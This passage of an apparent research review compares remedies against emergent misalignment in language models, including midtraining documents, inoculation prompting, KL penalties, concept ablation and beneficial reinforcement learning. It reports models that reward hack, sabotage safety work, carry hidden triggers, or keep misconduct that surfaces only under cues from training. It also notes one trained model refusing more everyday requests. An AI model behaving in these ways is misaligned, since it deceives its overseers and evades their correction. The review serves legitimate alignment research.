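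The quality of the documents may also matter. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits improved its behavior on most but not all safety tests. The researchers had spent weeks without positive results, and their early models could state the traits but did not yet reliably show them in conversation. Geodesic Research, the organization behind Tice's study, now says that alignment pretraining is not a universal solution once a model goes through the training companies use for their products.

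The studies by Li, Tice and OpenAI cover only part of the possible combinations:

| Documents | Followed by examples of good conduct | Followed by reasoning training without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of a spec | Much less misconduct in agents | Not covered |
| Accounts of AI behavior | Better answers to questions, agents not tested | No consistent effect on agents |

An experiment that tests every combination of documents and later training on one base model would show which difference matters. Researchers would train copies of the model on spec documents, Tice's documents, or an equal amount of unrelated text. They would then give each copy examples of good conduct, reasoning training, or the examples followed by reasoning training, and run the same agent tests on all of them. If spec documents still reduced misconduct after reasoning training alone, and Tice's did not,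 the documents would explain the conflict. If both kinds of documents reduced misconduct only in copies that had received the examples, the later training would explain it. Repeating the experiment with several seeds and a second, larger model would show whether chance or the choice of model was responsible.

### When later training disagrees

Baines and colleagues ran part of this experiment with a task in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who hire the cheapest crew. The two motives led to the same choice in the fine-tuning examples but to different choices in the test.

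When the later training consisted of examples, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model trained without charter documents. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, midtraining gave a moderate benefit before reinforcement learning, which shrank slightly during it. In some of its reasoning, the model quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The type of later training therefore matters even when the documents are the same, although this test did not involve agents or training on mathematics and code.

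Reinforcement learning does not always erase the effect of midtraining. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to teach a 120-billion-parameter model that unsafe behavior belongs only in a context marked by an invented word. They then trained it on unsafe data in that context. Outside the context, the model misbehaved less than models without this midtraining, both after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning. But the method did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and it did not outperform a simpler method applied during fine-tuning.

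Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when a few fine-tuning examples contradict the documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other. After 8,192 ambiguous examples, the charter model followed the charter in 90% of conflicts, and the other model chose the cheapest crew in 92%. When 2% of the examples (164) favored the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%. Both versions of the charter model talked about the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so conversations with the model would not have revealed the change.

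In a linear model, contradictory examples have a similar effect. Let two features have values of 1 or −1 and agree in 98% of the examples. The variance along their difference is then 0.04 instead of zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the error in that direction by 0.996, so about 13% of it remains after 512 steps, the number Baines and colleagues used for fine-tuning. If the features always agreed, training would not reduce this error. The learning rate is arbitrary and the match with the charter model's 13% is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a small number of contradictory examples can outweigh a starting tendency.

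The method used for the replacement test was somewhat more resistant to reversed fine-tuning examples. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples for Qwen2.5, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining, compared with 65% without it. With 20% reversed, the midtrained model misbehaved as often as the original instruction-tuned one. Qwen3 reached that point only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

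Documents also appear to work less well against associations that a model already has. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) midtrained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a grader) as acceptable. They hoped this would keep models that later learned to reward hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The midtrained models did describe reward hacking favorably, but they still showed strong emergent misalignment after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents could predictably steer later generalization when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an existing one. The link between cream cheese and affordability was probably new to Llama, or at least weak, whereas models have been trained on a lot of text about AIs that cheat and then turn against people.

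## Changing the data or the update during alignment fine-tuning

Midtraining changes the model before alignment fine-tuning. Developers can instead change the fine-tuning itself, for example by adding examples or restricting how the weights can change. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on emergent misalignment, where it is clear that the model should learn the narrow task but not misconduct everywhere else. A remedy can fail by leaving the misconduct in place or by preventing the model from learning the task.

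### Examples that separate the candidates

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which the intended behavior and the alternatives differ, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" fitted the data equally well. The obvious missing examples were ones where the user was wrong. Training improved the model's mathematics but also made it confirm more wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine.

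The added examples must be close to the behavior they are meant to protect. Examples of correcting users about divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong divisors, but examples about capital cities did not. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to color points according to a trigger word, then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions. The reversal spread to every other category of words. Examples with a single word from another category, such as food, restored the colors for that word and few others. Examples with five words helped other categories too, but words for negative emotions, which were closest to the reversed words, recovered least.

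A developer who doesn't know which examples are missing can let models choose them. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, scored each example $d$ in a general collection of harmless conversations by

$$s_d=\frac{\overline{L}_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $L_{\text{al}}$ is the loss of a well-behaved model on the example's answer, $\overline{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several models that the researchers deliberately misaligned using other datasets, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The score is high when the misaligned models assign a much lower probability to a good answer than the well-behaved model does.

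After Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful legal advice, it gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions. Adding 5% of randomly chosen conversations lowered this to 2.3%, and adding the same number of high-scoring ones lowered it to 0.8%. The model still learned to give bad legal advice. However, 15% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 23% without a defense and 1% before fine-tuning. Each figure comes from a single run.

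### Learning several solutions and choosing one

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed an earlier method for image and text classifiers that makes the rival solutions explicit. It trains a network with several output layers, called heads, each of which has to fit the labeled data. The heads also have to differ on unlabeled inputs from the new situation. The loss is

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i),$$

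where $L(f_i)$ is the ordinary training loss of head $i$. The term $I(f_i,f_j)$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled inputs, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other. The last term keeps a head from giving every new input the same label.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because one head could copy another and reverse its answers on the new inputs. The two heads would then disagree on every input but rely on the same feature, and the mutual information between their answers would be as high as for two identical heads. If one head instead classifies cows and camels by the animal and the other by the background, and the two features are unrelated in the new photographs, the mutual information is zero. A person can then label a few photographs on which the heads disagree, such as a cow in a desert, and keep the head that classifies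 them correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested this by training on photographs in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land, then measuring accuracy on the combination of bird and background that was classified worst. Two networks trained independently and combined in the usual way reached 34.8%. Using a few labels to pick the better of the two raised accuracy only to 36.0%, because both had learned the background. Two heads trained to differ reached 82.4%.

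The method roughly doubles the computation per training step, and it needs unlabeled inputs for which the features predict different labels. It also did not outperform other methods in every comparison. On a set of celebrity portraits, its worst-group accuracy was 55%, while a competing method reached 81% when its settings were tuned with group labels.

*CoinRun* (2023) applies the same idea to goals. An agent first trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. It then saw levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward there, and formed two hypotheses about the reward. After one hypothesis was selected, the agent continued training on the reward that hypothesis predicted and pursued the coin. For a language model, the equivalent would be to keep several fine-tuned versions that fit the same conversations and have people judge them where their responses differ.

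### Penalties on change

A developer can instead penalize the model for departing from its earlier behavior. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before fine-tuning and $A$ a set of prompts that the original model answers well. A KL penalty changes the loss to

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0;x)\big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word piece. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, the average divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F_A\,\delta$, where the matrix $F_A$ measures how strongly each change alters the predictions on $A$. The penalty therefore holds the model in place along a direction that the task data leave open, provided that moving along it changes the answers to prompts in $A$. A direction that affects neither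 the task nor $A$ stays open.

In the linear model of narrow fine-tuning, a harmful tendency $h=w_0+w_1ac$, trained only on insecure code, rose to $1/(1+a^2)$ on all other requests. Suppose the loss also includes a penalty $\tfrac12\lambda w_0^2$ for any change on those other requests. The total loss is then zero only if $w_0=0$ and $aw_1=1$, so with enough training the tendency stays confined to code, however small $\lambda$ is. If the penalty is applied to the coding requests instead, it multiplies the tendency by $1/(1+\lambda)$ both on code and elsewhere, and the model learns less of the task.

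Azarbal and colleagues applied the penalty to separate alignment data, about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and looked for methods that taught the model to give such advice without affecting its behavior on other subjects. Besides the KL penalty, they tested:

- training on a mixture of both datasets
- keeping the model's activations on the alignment data close to their original values
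- removing the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment data
- training on pairs of good and bad answers
- two methods that restrict low-rank updates

Mixing in the 300 examples did not preserve good conduct. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and the paired answers gave the best combinations of good conduct and task performance, although making either stricter still reduced task performance. In the experiment with divisors, the method that removed conflicting updates did best, but results varied widely across the six seeds.

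A reader was surprised that the penalty worked so much better than mixing, since both push the model toward good answers on the same prompts. One possible reason is that the penalty starts at zero and uses the original model's full probabilities, while training on answers someone else wrote can itself change the model.

Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the task prompts, which, judging by the linear model, is the worse choice. In models trained on bad medical advice, the penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%, and bad answers to medical questions from 51.7% to 35.8%. Misaligned answers fell by a much larger proportion, so the prediction of equal reductions was too pessimistic. But on algebra problems that swapped the operators' meanings, accuracy was 30% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese.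 The harm therefore depends on how far the new task departs from what the model already does. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

### Another explanation for the examples

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the answers unchanged but adds an instruction to the training prompts requesting the unwanted behavior, then removes it when the model is used. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often in capitals.

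They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code. Misconduct fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. A similar placebo instruction, which did not mention the flaws in the code, did not reduce misconduct in this way.

The linear model suggests two reasons why the method might work. Suppose the instruction alone already produces a share $e$ of the behavior that the examples demand, and let $s$ be the scale of the feature "this instruction is present". Gradient descent then raises the tendency on prompts without the instruction by

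$$\frac{1-e}{1+s^2}.$$

If the instruction fully produces the behavior, the model has nothing left to learn. Otherwise, it attaches part of what it learns to the instruction.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found evidence for the first reason. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behavior before training generally protected better when used during training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that depends on an invented association protected a model only after the model had learned the association. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues for the second reason. If a model has tied a behavior to its training prompt, any change of prompt at testing can make the behavior seem to disappear. Unrelated instructions gave weak results, however, which suggests that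 this effect is not the whole explanation.

The method takes little effort but is sensitive to wording. In Wichers and colleagues' version of the divisor experiment, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. The method also worked less well in Kaczér and colleagues' small Qwen model, where the rate of misaligned answers after training on medical advice fell only from 19.8% to 9.8%.

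MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation to reward hacking in November 2025. Their models learned to exploit flawed graders in reinforcement-learning environments that Anthropic uses for real products. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. According to *Conditional misalignment*, inoculation reduced this wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that inoculation breaks a link, learned in pretraining, between cheating on a task and being a bad actor in general.

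The evidence from outside Anthropic is less clear. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's study of the same phenomenon in open environments. A reader pointed out that the instruction to hack led to the highest average misconduct, although most rates were low and the margins of error were wide.

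### Adding or removing a concept's direction

Developers can also change the model's activations during training. One such method, preventative steering, works much like inoculation. Researchers compute an "evil" vector $v$, the average difference between a model's activations when it follows an evil instruction and when it follows a helpful one. They add a multiple of $v$ to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the added vector already pushes the model toward evil, fitting the examples puts less pressure on the weights to change in ways that make the model more evil.

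Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, does the opposite. It removes the concept's direction from the activations while the model trains. If $v$ has length 1, an activation $a$ becomes

$$\tilde a=a-(a\cdot v)\,v.$$

Later parts of the network cannot use the component along $v$, so the loss does not depend on it. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches earlier layers at this point also has no component along $v$. Strengthening the concept therefore does not directly lower the loss. The developer restores the direction when training ends.

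The example of two features that always agree shows why this can settle an open direction. Gradient descent from zero gave both features a weight of 0.5. Setting the second feature to zero during training keeps its weight at zero, and the first feature's weight grows to 1. The model gives the intended output of 1 on the input $(1,-1)$, where the features disagree. But if the developer removed the direction $(1,1)$ by mistake, the model would have no training signal.

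Ablation depends on finding the right direction. That is difficult for emergent misalignment, where removing the direction associated with insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse. Ablation may also fail if the model can learn to use another direction for the same purpose during training.

Kaczér and colleagues' results for preventative steering show that changing activations can interfere with learning, though they did not test ablation. Across four datasets, steering reduced broad misconduct by an average of 96.6%. It also reduced bad answers to medical questions from 51.7% to 29.7% in the model trained to give them. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, while strong steering lowered it to 38%. A model in reinforcement learning has to produce good attempts before it can learn from them, and the added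 evil vector probably interferes with that. Inoculation prompting matched ordinary training in the same experiment, at 91%.

### Rewarding beneficial conduct in varied situations

If training on one kind of bad behavior can make a model worse in general, training on good behavior might have the opposite effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They trained one model on a mixture in which these conversations made up 5%, and another, with the same amount of computation, on ordinary reinforcement-learning data alone.

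The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. A third model, whose 5% consisted only of health conversations, did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it scored 0.40 for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary model.

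A further control used the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. It produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests, so the gains depended on the reward and not on the conversations alone. For reinforcement learning, this is stronger evidence of broad transfer than the midtraining studies provide, because good conduct was part of what training rewarded here.

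The drawback was that the model became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of the questions in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%. Refusals do not explain the gains, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models answered.

The published margins of error cover variation between test questions, not between training runs, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random seed. The study also does not show which motive the model learned. A model that seeks reward would also satisfy the graders' criteria, and varied training strengthens reward-seeking along with the intended motive. The improvement persisted on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, although the average gain on these tests was smaller, at 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the model only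 learned to behave well on artificial tests.

### Misconduct that remains under certain prompts

Most evaluations of these remedies use ordinary questions that contain no cues from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues argue that such tests can miss misconduct when a remedy has confined it to particular contexts instead of removing it. They studied mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

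| Remedy | Ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% harmless chat mixed with insecure code (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% misaligned | 25.0%, in a coding template |
| 10,000 harmless chats after insecure code (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41%, in a coding template |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1%, when the prompt mentions teaching |

The last row revises the original result on educational requests, which are a natural form of inoculation. The models trained on those requests had seemed harmless because nobody had tested them with similar prompts. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%. Later training on harmless chats nearly removed the misconduct even when the cue was present, so the problem does not affect all three remedies equally.

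The cue can also be non-technical. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and none to a user who was bored on a road trip.

Giving chat requests their own feature in the linear model reproduces this pattern. Let $h=w_0+w_1c+w_2d$, where $c$ marks code and $d$ marks chat. The target is $h=1$ for the harmful code and $h=0$ for the harmless chat. Gradient descent from zero ends at $w_0=\tfrac13$, $w_1=\tfrac23$ and $w_2=-\tfrac13$. Training on the harmless data leaves the shared tendency $w_0$ in place, but $w_2$ cancels it on chat, so a test with ordinary chat questions gives $h=0$. A chat question inside a coding template has both features and gets $h=\tfrac23$.

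With inoculation, the training instruction can become a cue for the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with GPT-4.1, adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31% of answers after training without inoculation. When given the training instruction, they did so almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The behavior leaked much less with a different instruction.

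*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are more likely to bring the behavior back if they produce activations similar to those of the inoculation prompt. Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts do this.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas Anthropic applied inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and reasons before it answers. Both differences seem to reduce misconduct. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong trivia answers instead of another model's, its misconduct rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and the misconduct disappeared under similar prompts. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, but training on the same answers without the reasoning also reduced it, to 6.3%. Nobody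 has run the full test in reinforcement learning. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting* proposes additional consistency training to remove the remaining misconduct.

Reinforcement learning does not prevent the problem in general. After MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had learned to reward hack, safety training on chat-like prompts removed their misconduct in chat, but up to 70% of the misconduct remained in some agentic tests.

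The objection clearly applies to the conversations Kaczér and colleagues selected, which are a form of mixing. It probably also applies to a KL penalty on alignment data, because the penalty directly restrains the model only on the prompts it uses, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test penalties or steering. Under concept ablation, a model could still learn to misbehave in one context through directions the developer left in place, although the method adds no phrase that could become a trigger. Beneficial reinforcement learning adds data with no bad behavior to hide, but the rest of the training might still reward misconduct in some contexts, and the published tests did not search for cues matching those contexts. Diversify and Disambiguate does not suppress a learned behavior, but a head chosen on one set of inputs may still fail on inputs of another kind.

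### Directions that nobody has identified

The remedies differ in how much a developer has to know. Concept ablation requires knowing the direction of the unwanted concept, while inoculation requires a description, and a general one can be enough. For example, Tan and colleagues' instruction about malice worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which contained nothing malicious. They also blocked a hidden trigger by telling the model that it was evil only when "an unusual token" appeared, without naming the token.

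Other remedies don't require a description of the fault, only inputs that reveal it. Diversify and Disambiguate can find a rival feature that nobody has named if that feature varies in the unlabeled data. Choosing training levels by regret can likewise expose an unknown proxy if some available level separates the proxy from the goal. Neither method can vary a condition that is constant in all the data a developer has.

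Broad training may still help with such a condition if good conduct generalizes. The linear model gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose the harmless data cover $k$ kinds of request, each with its own feature. The harmful tendency on a kind that appears nowhere in training is then

$$w_0=\frac{1}{k+2}.$$

The tendency falls from 0.5 with no harmless data to 0.1 with eight kinds, but never reaches zero. On a covered request inside a coding template, however, it rises from $\tfrac23$ with one kind to 0.9 with eight, because the model attributes more of the fault to code. Harmless examples inside coding templates would correct this, but a developer would have to know that the template matters. The health-only experiment is the best evidence that good conduct can spread to unfamiliar kinds of request, though the size of the benefit also varied between tests there.

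Using a KL penalty requires the least knowledge of what might go wrong. If the prompts are varied enough, the penalty can limit changes that nobody anticipated, but it also limits improvements. If the original model already had an undiscovered fault on those prompts, the penalty helps preserve it.
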